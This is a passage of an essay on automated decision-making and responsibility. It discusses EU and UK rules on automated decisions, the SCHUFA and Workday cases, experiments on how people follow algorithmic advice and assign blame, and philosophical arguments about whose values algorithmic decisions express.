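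That moves the decision from the bank to the credit agency, but it does not show that the refusal reflected the agency's values. The bank still has to choose which scores are inadequate. Under the threshold rule for moles, a bank that refuses everyone with more than a 10% chance of defaulting treats a bad loan as nine times as bad as turning away a good customer. SCHUFA might think that far too cautious. The refusal would then reflect both SCHUFA's choices about what to measure and the bank's choice about how much risk to accept.

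Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how much it influences what lenders do. Two banks could receive the same scores and use them differently. One might refuse 97 of every 100 applicants below its cutoff without looking any further. At the other, loan officers might review the same applicants' accounts and lend to 45 of every 100. The score is very probably a decision when the first bank uses it and probably not when the second does, although SCHUFA did the same thing for both. This is the legal counterpart of the point that a descriptive system becomes prescriptive when people treat its output as a verdict.

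Refusal rates alone could mislead. A third bank might investigate every applicant independently and still refuse 97 of the 100, because the scores are accurate. To find out whether its officers draw strongly on the score, we would need to know what they would have decided if the score had been higher.

Article 22 covers a score if lenders always follow it but not if they give it little attention, whatever value judgements are hidden in its weights. Once the Article applies, the right to information may reveal those weights. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a February 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the relevant authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied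 the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

The applicant has a right to this information and can use it to challenge the refusal. The loan officer who formally refuses her has no right to it. The Court of Justice recognised that banks generally act on scores they cannot explain, which is very close to what Zeiser calls an attributability gap. But it treated this as a problem for the applicant, not for the bank.

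### Enforcing and amending Article 22

In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22 and a related duty to inform people. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently shut out some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

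Someone at Uber presumably had to choose how low a driver's rating could fall before he lost his income, which is a value judgement about customers' satisfaction and drivers' livelihoods. But the authority found that the decisions were fully automated and that Uber had told drivers too little about them, and it could have found the same if Uber had set the limit higher or lower.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. According to Rijo, the Commission wants to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The Court of Justice adopted that reading in the SCHUFA case, holding that a company can break the rule even if the person concerned never invokes it. This matters because many people do not know that software has made a decision about them. An applicant who receives only a short refusal letter, for example, has little reason to object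 to a score she has never heard of.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. Whether Article 22 forbids automated decisions or allows them with safeguards is a separate question from what counts as one, so a more permissive rule could leave the SCHUFA court's broad meaning of "decision" unchanged.

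### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The United Kingdom relaxed its rule on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Companies may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

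Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on this test on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, defines "decision" broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. This definition seems broad enough to include a score or a ranking, as in the SCHUFA case.

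The draft excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the shop made the decision. But if a lettings platform analyses a person's rental history, ratings and behaviour and then stops him from letting a property, the system has made a judgement about him.

This line may be hard to draw in practice. An app that suspends every driver with an average rating below 4.5 is applying a simple rule, but it is also evaluating drivers from information about them. A points system with three published weights is similar. The distinction still makes some sense. If a lender refuses everyone who missed a payment in the past year, the value judgement is in the rule, where anyone can read it and ask the lender to defend it. If a model combines 50 pieces of information, perhaps no one ever judged how much each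 should count.

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to review each decision before it takes effect, consider the data and factors behind it, and have the authority to change it. The reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful, but it would not be if she only entered the data and left the rest to the system.

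Typing in data is roughly what Celantano did, but the Australian letter fits the British test badly because the template did not analyse anything about Pintarich. The letter may therefore not have been an automated decision either, only a costly clerical mistake.

In the ICO's view, designing or building a system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies the system to a particular person and cannot change that person's outcome. The dermatologist who set the 5% threshold for moles would therefore have no involvement in any patient's case, although every recommendation reflects her judgement. This rule is reasonable if the purpose is to make sure that someone can still correct a mistake, but it would be a poor way to find out whose values a recommendation reflects.

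The test also applies to shortlists. If Susan reads only the 30 applications that her program picked from 300, she is meaningfully involved in the final choice. But if no one looks at the other 270 before the employer rejects them, those rejections are solely automated, and the employer has to provide safeguards for them. Many employers may be in this position without knowing it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

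Article 22A is about influence, like the SCHUFA ruling, but the test is the person's influence rather than the score's. It is also the rule most likely to expose a hidden value judgement, because reviewers have to understand the program's "logic". How much it exposes depends largely on whether "logic" includes the weights. A recruiter might learn in training which information the program uses and how often it makes mistakes, and still not know that experience counts for 60% of the total. If her training also had to cover the weights, she could see the judgement and disagree with it. The final guidance could briefly specify whether training must cover them.

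The draft guidance was not yet final in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The statutory test has applied since February, but the draft's criteria for meeting it could change.

### Whether a software vendor acts for the employer

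The US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may show how far a software company is liable for rejections its customers issue. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. The proposed class claims allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

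Workday did not reject anyone in its own name, so an important question is whether it acted as the employers' agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. A recruitment consultant hired to reject unsuitable applications, for example, would naturally be called the employer's agent. The plaintiff has to show that a company can be in a similar position when the software it sells does this work.

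In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The ruling allowed the claims to continue but did not establish that they were true.

Workday wants to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. The case concerns three features built by two companies, and each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about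 age, but Workday says there is no evidence that the features scored most of them.

SCHUFA also argued that its customers made the real decisions, but it lost because those customers nearly always followed its scores. Workday's argument may be stronger on the facts, at least against a single ruling that covers everyone. If one employer hides all low-scoring applications and another never looks at the scores, the software influences only the first employer's rejections.

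Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the applicants describe being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail anyway, so finding out whether the features made a difference would require comparing how often similar applicants failed at the two groups of employers.

Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Even if the applicants win, a finding of agency would settle only liability. An employer's agent can be liable for discrimination even if nobody there holds the preferences in its software.

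Discrimination law can expose a hidden value judgement only if the judgement disadvantages a group that the law protects. The federal age discrimination statute protects workers aged 40 or over. If a program favoured promise over experience without the recruiter knowing, it might well disadvantage older applicants and lead to a claim. A program that favoured experience would hide the same kind of judgement from the recruiter, but it would more often disadvantage younger people, who have no claim under that statute.

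### The same hire under each rule

Suppose Susan glances at the top of her program's list, as she does for almost every job, and hires the veteran instead of the newcomer. The comparison below extends the reasoning of the Australian test and the SCHUFA case to a private recruiter, although the test applies to public officials and the case was about credit.

| Rule | Who or what decided? | What could reveal the preference for experience? |
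|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich*, majority | Susan, because she reached a conclusion and acted on it | Nothing in the test |
| *Pintarich*, Kerr's dissent | Susan, because she had authority and her act looks like a decision | Nothing in the test |
| SCHUFA | Whoever produced the ranking, because she relies on it so heavily | The newcomer's right to information about the logic |
| UK Article 22A | The program, because a glance is not meaningful involvement | Training for reviewers, if it covers the weights |
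| Agency claim, as in *Mobley* | Left open, because the claim is about who is liable | Evidence of harm to a protected group |

None of these answers depends on whether Susan agrees with the program, so the law's answer can differ from Zeiser's. Susan might study the weights, change them until they match her priorities, and then let the program reject people without looking at their applications herself. On Zeiser's view, those rejections are largely her own, but under the British draft they are solely automated, because she did all her thinking before anyone applied.

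Now imagine that she reads every application carefully, has had the training and often overrules the program, but relies on its mark for "skills". That mark comes from a model trained on past promotions. Her involvement is meaningful by any legal standard, and each rejection is lawful and carries her name. Yet some of the rejections depend on a view of what makes a good employee that she has never seen and might not share.

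## How human reviewers behave and whom observers hold responsible

Many reviewers are less careful than a recruiter who reads every application. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) describes what the UK regulator learned from more than 30 employers that agreed to discuss their hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that the software only supported decisions made by their managers. The ICO concluded that many were probably letting the software make some decisions by itself.

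The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the same report, explains how this happens. A typical tool scores each candidate's suitability, and a manager looks at the scores and selects people for the next stage. Employers argued that this selection was human involvement, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. In its main example, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

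The scores depend on weights that recruiters set for traits such as adaptability. So even the red rejections may reflect the manager's values if she set the weights herself, but they probably don't if head office set the weights and she has never considered them.

The ICO gathered its evidence through voluntary conversations, not an audit, and refers to "most" or "many" employers instead of measuring a share of decisions. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than the rest. Still, the findings are a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, and the manager in the example could truthfully say the same. The update also suggests that few businesses report fully automated decisions because many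 systems keep a human involved. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", but the recruitment study shows that this label can be wrong.

### Following and overruling advice

We can tell whether a tool changed a decision only if we know what the person would have decided without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool changed the decisions of 528 people in the United States who screened CVs for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic; the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

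Without AI advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates or only the non-White candidates for a well-paid job, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. When the AI had a milder bias, copied from real language models, it favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

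The AI's recommendations affected even participants who rated them as poor. Their chance of favouring White candidates for a well-paid job was about 45 percentage points lower when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI.

Participants could have produced these figures without blindly obeying the AI, because the four candidates were about equally good. Anyone who used the advice only to break a tie would have reproduced the AI's preference exactly. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to.

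It also does not show that participants adopted a racial preference. Each participant saw only two sets of biased recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern, and they may have taken a recommendation as evidence of ability. If so, they were in the same position as Herbert, the recruiter who unknowingly followed a biased program. Wilson and colleagues did not measure whether participants would have accepted the preference once they knew about it.

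In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and compared their judgements before and after they saw a program's advice. The researchers had altered the program's data so that its advice was right only half the time. On average, participants gave up one correct answer because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice, so the program made them slightly less accurate overall. About half never gave up a correct answer.

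Some participants also saw which features of the car had most affected the program's estimate. People who found the program more transparent tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes of mind. This is some evidence against the proposal that explanations will help people to take responsibility. But the finding depends mostly on correlations between questionnaire answers, and receiving explanations correlated only weakly with harmful changes (about 0.1).

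A car has a market price, so the experiment measures how often people miss errors and not whether they take on a program's values.

Other studies find more resistance to algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges followed one risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that people in several other studies often overrode the advice they received. In a 2019 experiment, advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases.

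Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI. Such rates are easy to misread because people also agree with advice when they have already reached the same conclusion. A judge who agrees with a tool in 70 of 100 cases may have changed her mind in 40 of them or in none.

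Overruling a tool is better evidence than following it that a reviewer used her own judgement, though she may have used it badly. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites evaluations in which American judges who overruled the tools mostly did so to detain people the tools recommended releasing. Several studies also found that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on similar White ones.

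The same people may follow a tool in some cases and ignore it in others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones, a difference that an average rate of agreement would not show.

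Relying on software can also be sensible. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that helps people check claims a court may grant because the defendant has not responded. In a sample of 204, the program raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by more than 25%. Many of the questions were largely factual, such as whether the defendant had agreed to the debt, so a reviewer who gets more of them right with the program's help has not obviously given up any value judgement.

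### Scores that change how people weigh risk

Green and Chen's experiment probably comes closest to separating beliefs from priorities. Their earlier study, *Disparate Interactions*, looked at how people use risk assessments. According to *Man and machine*, the algorithm's advice made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's. But a score might also change how much people care about risk, and a simple comparison of decisions with and without the score can't distinguish this from a change in how risky someone seems.

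Green and Chen asked 2,140 laypeople to consider either defendants awaiting trial or people applying for government loans to improve their homes. In each setting, only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. About three quarters of the participants decided whether to detain each defendant or whether to reject each loan application, while the rest only estimated the risk. Green and Chen used these estimates to infer how risky each defendant or applicant had seemed to the participants who made decisions. They kept the two tasks separate because asking someone to estimate a risk might make her give it more weight in her decision.

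In the loan setting, the algorithm lowered participants' average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen calculate that if participants had weighed risk as they did without the algorithm, the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. Instead it rose to 23.2%. Participants without the algorithm had an 8.7% chance of rejecting an applicant whose risk of default they estimated at 30%, while those with it had an 18.8% chance.

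Green and Chen's statistical model makes it possible to estimate how much the weighing changed. If *r* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, the logarithm of the odds of rejection is

without the algorithm: −4.15 + 0.60*r*

with the algorithm: −3.41 + 0.65*r*

Rejection and approval are equally likely when this equals zero, at a risk of about 69% without the algorithm and 52% with it. The threshold rule for moles converts these risks into a ratio of harms. Without the algorithm, participants acted as if turning away a good borrower was about 2.2 times as bad as making a bad loan. With it, the ratio was only about 1.1. Few applicants seemed that risky, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but participants were clearly more cautious when they saw the score.

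Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the algorithm's estimates were less supportive of basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The algorithm reported a risk but made no recommendation, so participants could not have copied its designers' view of how bad a default is. Apparently, just seeing the number led them to give risk more weight. This differs slightly from Zeiser's attributability gap, in which the values come from the tool. Here the new weighting may not have been attributable to anyone, because the designers had not chosen it and the participants had not knowingly accepted it.

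The main limitation is that the people who estimated the risks were not the people who made the decisions, so the change is inferred from averages. The participants were also laypeople making quick decisions online, and experienced judges or loan officers might react differently.

### When there is no clear moment of decision

Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, argues that when software influences people in ways nobody intended, we may be unable to tell when the human decided. For example, a score might change someone's priorities without her noticing.

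Suppose a loan officer opens a file and sees a 30% risk of default at the top of the screen. She reads the rest of the file looking for trouble, finds a late payment from four years ago and rejects the application. The bank's records show exactly when she clicked. But she may have already decided because of the 30% figure before she read anything else, or she might have rejected the application without seeing the figure, and she may not know which.

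If we can't find the moment of decision, it is hard to tell whether the loan officer had the knowledge and control that accountability usually requires. However, unaided decisions often lack a clear moment too. A recruiter may turn against an applicant because of the first line of a CV, then spend ten minutes collecting reasons. Experiments like Green and Chen's can show that a score influenced a group without identifying when any one person decided. Crompton's problem is therefore more serious for someone judging a particular loan officer than for someone deciding whether the bank should use the score.

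### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame whoever clicked the button, even if she had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it. A faulty system may then stay in use because people think the reviewer was at fault.

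The manager who barely looked at the red candidates could easily end up like this. If one of those candidates proved discrimination, her employer could point out that she had been trained to review every score. The criticism would be partly fair, since she skipped work she should have done. But if she had 600 applications and one afternoon, her employer had given her a job she could finish only by skipping some applications.

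Several experiments have tested whom people blame. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two, in which a total of 780 participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly classified a patient as low priority and the patient died. In some versions a nurse had to authorise each of the system's decisions, in others she only monitored the system and could step in, and in the rest it ran without human oversight.

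Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she authorised decisions or only monitored them. They also rated the hospital's IT staff, who designed the system, and its board, which commissioned it, about the same in both cases. Ratings of all three changed when there was no oversight, and the nurse's changed most. So a hospital that moves a nurse from approving every decision to only monitoring them may reduce her control without reducing the blame she can expect.

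The second experiment, with 520 of the participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but blamed the nurse just as much as before. The study describes this as blame shifting up the chain, but it seems more accurate to say that participants added blame higher up without taking any away from the nurse. The effects were fairly small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The result therefore supports only half of Elish's idea, since bad design did not excuse the person closest to the accident but did lead participants to blame others more.

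*Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a representative survey of 1,653 people in Germany. Participants read about a doctor who checked a scan for a tumour with advice from either an AI system or a colleague. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the doctor's responsibility at 5.22 on average when the adviser was an AI and 5.02 when it was a colleague. When the diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's rating was almost the same whether she had followed bad advice or overruled good advice.

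The AI received less responsibility than the colleague (1.78 against 3.49), and the total for all the humans involved was lower when the adviser was an AI. Krügel and colleagues consider this a possible problem, because people who expect a machine to take some of the blame may tolerate more mistakes. But replacing the colleague with an AI also leaves one fewer human to hold responsible, so some of the fall in the total was to be expected.

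### Ownership and blame in the same study

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 participants to rate ownership as well as responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant read one of three stories about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first, the AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could examine and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors.

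| Average rating | AI organises documents | AI recommends | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was the reviewer's own | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| The reviewer was responsible | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| The AI was responsible | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

Ownership and the reviewer's responsibility both fell as the AI did more, whereas in the hospital experiments the nurse's exact role hardly mattered. This difference may arise because people care more about whether a human could have caught the mistake than about who formally approved the decision. The nurse could have stepped in whether her role was to authorise or to monitor, but a reviewer who looks only for procedural errors would probably miss a bad weighing of the evidence.

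Liu and Li's design cannot confirm this, because the stories changed the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and her opportunities to intervene together. The ownership questions asked whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement, which the stories had already more or less stated. The responsibility rating also combined legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent errors, so the study cannot show whether people separate owning a decision from deserving blame for it.

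Liu and Li's records are also incomplete. They screened 318 people and kept exactly 100 for each story, but they can no longer tell why they dropped the other 18 or whether any of those had already read a story. They also cannot reconstruct exactly how the survey assigned people to stories. The differences in the table are probably too large to result from dropping 18 people, but the missing records make the study harder to check or repeat.

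An older study, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), separated the kinds of responsibility more carefully. It ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, and covered eight kinds of responsibility. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned more of the duties and authority to humans. None of the eight questions covered whether a decision expressed the values of whoever made it.

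### What observers' judgements can show

These experiments measure what people think about responsibility, and people can be wrong. If a nurse had no way to spot the error, it would be unfair to blame her, even if every participant did. Elish's idea also depends on people sometimes blaming the wrong person. Observers' reactions matter more if our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. But even then, considered practices could count for more than a stranger's first reaction to a short story.

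Observers are even less able to judge attributability. Whether a reviewer's decision expressed her values depends on what she cares about and why she followed the advice, and observers know only what is in the story. Their ratings are most useful for predicting whom the public will blame, which a hospital should consider before asking a nurse to supervise a system she can't correct.

### An experiment on values people have not endorsed

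To test directly for values that people have not endorsed, researchers could keep the facts accurate and vary only how a program weighs them. One way would be to use pairs of job applicants with correct marks for experience and promise:

1. Participants choose between many pairs without advice, and the researchers estimate how much weight each person gives to experience.
2. Some weeks later, participants choose between new pairs. One group has no advice, a second follows or rejects recommendations from a program that gives experience a weight of 60%, and a third has a program that gives it 40%. Neither program displays its weights.
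3. The researchers reveal the weights, ask participants whether they accept them, and let them change their choices.
4. Later still, everyone chooses between more pairs without advice.

Suppose 100 people in each group had originally given experience a weight of about 45%. They should prefer the finalist with more promise of the two discussed earlier, because the more experienced applicant wins only if experience has a weight above about 57%. If 15 of the 100 people without advice chose the experienced applicant, compared with 45 of the 100 advised by the 60% program, the program would have changed about 30 choices. Missed errors could not explain the difference, because all the marks were correct.

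If most of the 45 reversed their choice when they saw the weights, that would be strong evidence that they had been acting on a value judgement they did not endorse. If they stood by it, the program might have persuaded them, or they might be inventing a justification. The last round would help distinguish these explanations, since people whose priorities had changed should keep choosing experience without the program.

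A similar experiment could test observers. Participants would read about the two doctors who followed a program's advice to leave a mole alone, one who shared its assessment of the risks and one who would have rejected it. The doctors would be equally careful, and their patients would have the same outcome. Participants would then rate separately how far each decision was the doctor's own, whether she owed the patient an explanation and whether she deserved blame. If their ratings of the two doctors differed for ownership but not for blame, they would be drawing much the same distinction as Watson.

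## When it matters whose values a decision expresses

Even if observers did draw this distinction, it might not matter much, since both doctors gave the same care and neither is to blame. According to Zeiser, whether such a gap is bad depends on how important the person's own agency is to the task and how significant the hidden value judgements are.

### Individual justice

A person may lose something when nobody judges their case afresh. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model seems unable to meet this ideal because it generalises from earlier cases.

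Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant missed hers because her son was in intensive care. An officer who hears this can see that it matters, although the form has no box for it, and the office could add one. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) calls this individualisation, and explains that more information makes a rule fit a person better but perfect individualisation is difficult.

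Twenty yes-or-no facts about each claimant allow 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If the office has records of 100,000 past claimants, at least 90% of the combinations will be missing from them. When a claimant's combination is missing, a model can assess her only by her resemblance to other people.

But officers generalise too. This one knows that a child in intensive care is a good excuse partly because she has heard of similar emergencies. A language model could also read the claimant's letter and recognise the excuse, so a person is no longer needed to notice a fact that nobody planned for. The argument is stronger if it is about how much the fact should count. Even then, the officer could decide by asking what the benefits system is for instead of what she personally cares about. Individual justice is therefore a better reason for having a person judge than for wanting the judgement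 to express that person's values.

### Dignity and the moral weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that something is lost even when a program reaches the same conclusion a human expert would have. The argument concerns serious decisions within an existing relationship, such as a judge's sentence or a doctor's choice of treatment. Susienka uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply for being a human moral agent.

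According to Susienka, a defendant facing life in prison receives this respect only if someone understands what the sentence means for his life, endorses it and takes responsibility for imposing it on him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reports a program's output does not bear it. The program cannot bear it either, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share the defendant's vulnerability. Susienka doubts that letting the judge override the program would be enough, because the judge would be under pressure to go along with it and would feel less responsible for the result.

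Susienka goes too far in writing that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A 4% chance of cancer is a good reason to leave a particular mole alone, and a doctor's experience also consists largely of knowledge about other patients.

Bearing the weight of a decision also differs from owning it in Zeiser's sense. The law may require a judge to give a burglar at least three years when she would have preferred one. She can still face him, explain the sentence and accept her part in imposing it, although the priorities behind it are the legislature's. Conversely, Susan largely owns the rejections she leaves to a program she has adjusted to her own values, but she bears none of their weight.

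Both ideas apply when a judge doesn't know what she is endorsing. If a risk score treats a defendant's youth as a reason for a longer sentence, and she relies on it without knowing this, she may feel the gravity of the sentence deeply, but she has not judged that youth should count against him.

Susienka also argues that people who hand over serious decisions damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. Applying a law to a real person keeps open the question of whether the law is right. For example, a judge might believe that previous convictions should count heavily, then change her mind after jailing several shoplifters who had long records but had stolen very little. If a program had supplied the weighting, the same sentences might have made her uneasy without her knowing which judgement to revise.

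This is probably the best practical reason to care about attributability, since it should persuade even people who find talk of dignity vague. Someone who can change the weighting has to know what it is and see its results, but that could be a sentencing commission rather than every judge.

### Public rules and noise

In some jobs, people's decisions should not express their own values. Two claimants with the same income, rent and number of children should receive the same benefit, whatever the officer assessing each claim thinks of thrift.

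In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a related complaint about noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Some judges are harsher than others in general, some are harsher about particular kinds of case, and the same judge may decide differently on different days.

Suppose one judge gives burglars 24 months on average, another gives similar burglars 12, and each judge's sentences vary by a month or two with mood. If one judge cares more about deterrence and the other about rehabilitation, the 12-month difference may well express their values, which is a sign that the sentences are their own. But for a burglar assigned to one of them at random, chance could add a year to his sentence. The variation with mood expresses nobody's values, so a tool that removed only that variation would leave the sentences just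 as much the judges' own.

The United States tried to reduce such variation with federal sentencing guidelines. *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice* (michaelgheller) recounts the objection that the guidelines made sentencing too mechanical. The critics José Cabranes, a judge, and Kate Stith, a law professor, argued that a fair sentence has to reflect the complexities of the particular case. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, for reasons unrelated to this debate, and most federal judges were happier. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that sentencing improved, because defendants are the ones who have to live with the variation. *A matter of justice* (Bonicalzi, 2022) describes the choice as a trade-off between uniformity and discretion.

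Human judgement can also make decisions less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which adding human review to even a simple algorithm tended to produce more mistakes. That is a good reason not to let people second-guess a prediction, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. But it does not help to decide how bad missing the date would be, because there may be no agreed answer to that question and so no way to count mistakes.

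### Whether some gaps are worth having

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that it is sometimes good for nobody to be responsible. He has in mind tragic choices, in which a person has two conflicting obligations and neither outweighs the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, has a duty to both. Whichever she saves, she may always feel that she wronged the other.

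Danaher writes that people can cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Handing it to another person may only move the burden, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice could reduce the total burden, but only if people accept that no one is responsible for the outcome.

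Danaher limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget remain just as responsible for the result. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless, and that it was often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice even before machines were involved.

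Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better, because nobody has to see how it traded one value against another. Zeiser, by contrast, proposes that users should see and endorse a tool's values. Hiding the trade-off may relieve the doctor, but the system still makes it. Suppose a program always saves the patient with more expected years of life. If 100 doctors each had to choose between a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old, tossing coins would save about 50 of the older patients, while the program would save none. The families of the older patients could reasonably ask why. Danaher's argument therefore seems a much better reason to spare doctors guilt than to hide the program's priorities from everyone.

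Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that a gap can be good even when the choice is not tragic and would distress nobody, because doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer. They imagine a government choosing whether officials or an AI system should decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. But when an official culpably refuses aid to someone entitled to it, the refusal is bad for the official as well as the applicant.

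A wrongdoer may suffer blame, punishment or guilt, but Mainz and colleagues think her life also goes worse even if nobody finds out what she did. In their example, a parent learns that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who defended herself, and no one will ever know who the attacker was. The parent still has reason to hope that it was not Anna.

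One objection is that automation also prevents officials from doing good. Mainz and colleagues reply that making a wrong decision may harm an official more than making a right one benefits her. But if she decides 950 applications rightly and 50 wrongly, her record is bad for her overall only if each wrong decision outweighs 19 right ones. Many of the 50 would also be honest mistakes, which are hardly wrongdoing. However, Mainz and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps, and accept that other reasons may outweigh it.

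Another of their examples is more relevant to attributability. Smith and Jones are racist recruiters who reject Black applicants, Smith with pleasure and Jones out of habit. Their decisions express their values perfectly, but it would be better to replace both recruiters with a fair program. So whether a person's ownership of decisions is worth preserving depends partly on how good the person's values are.

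### Volunteering for responsibility

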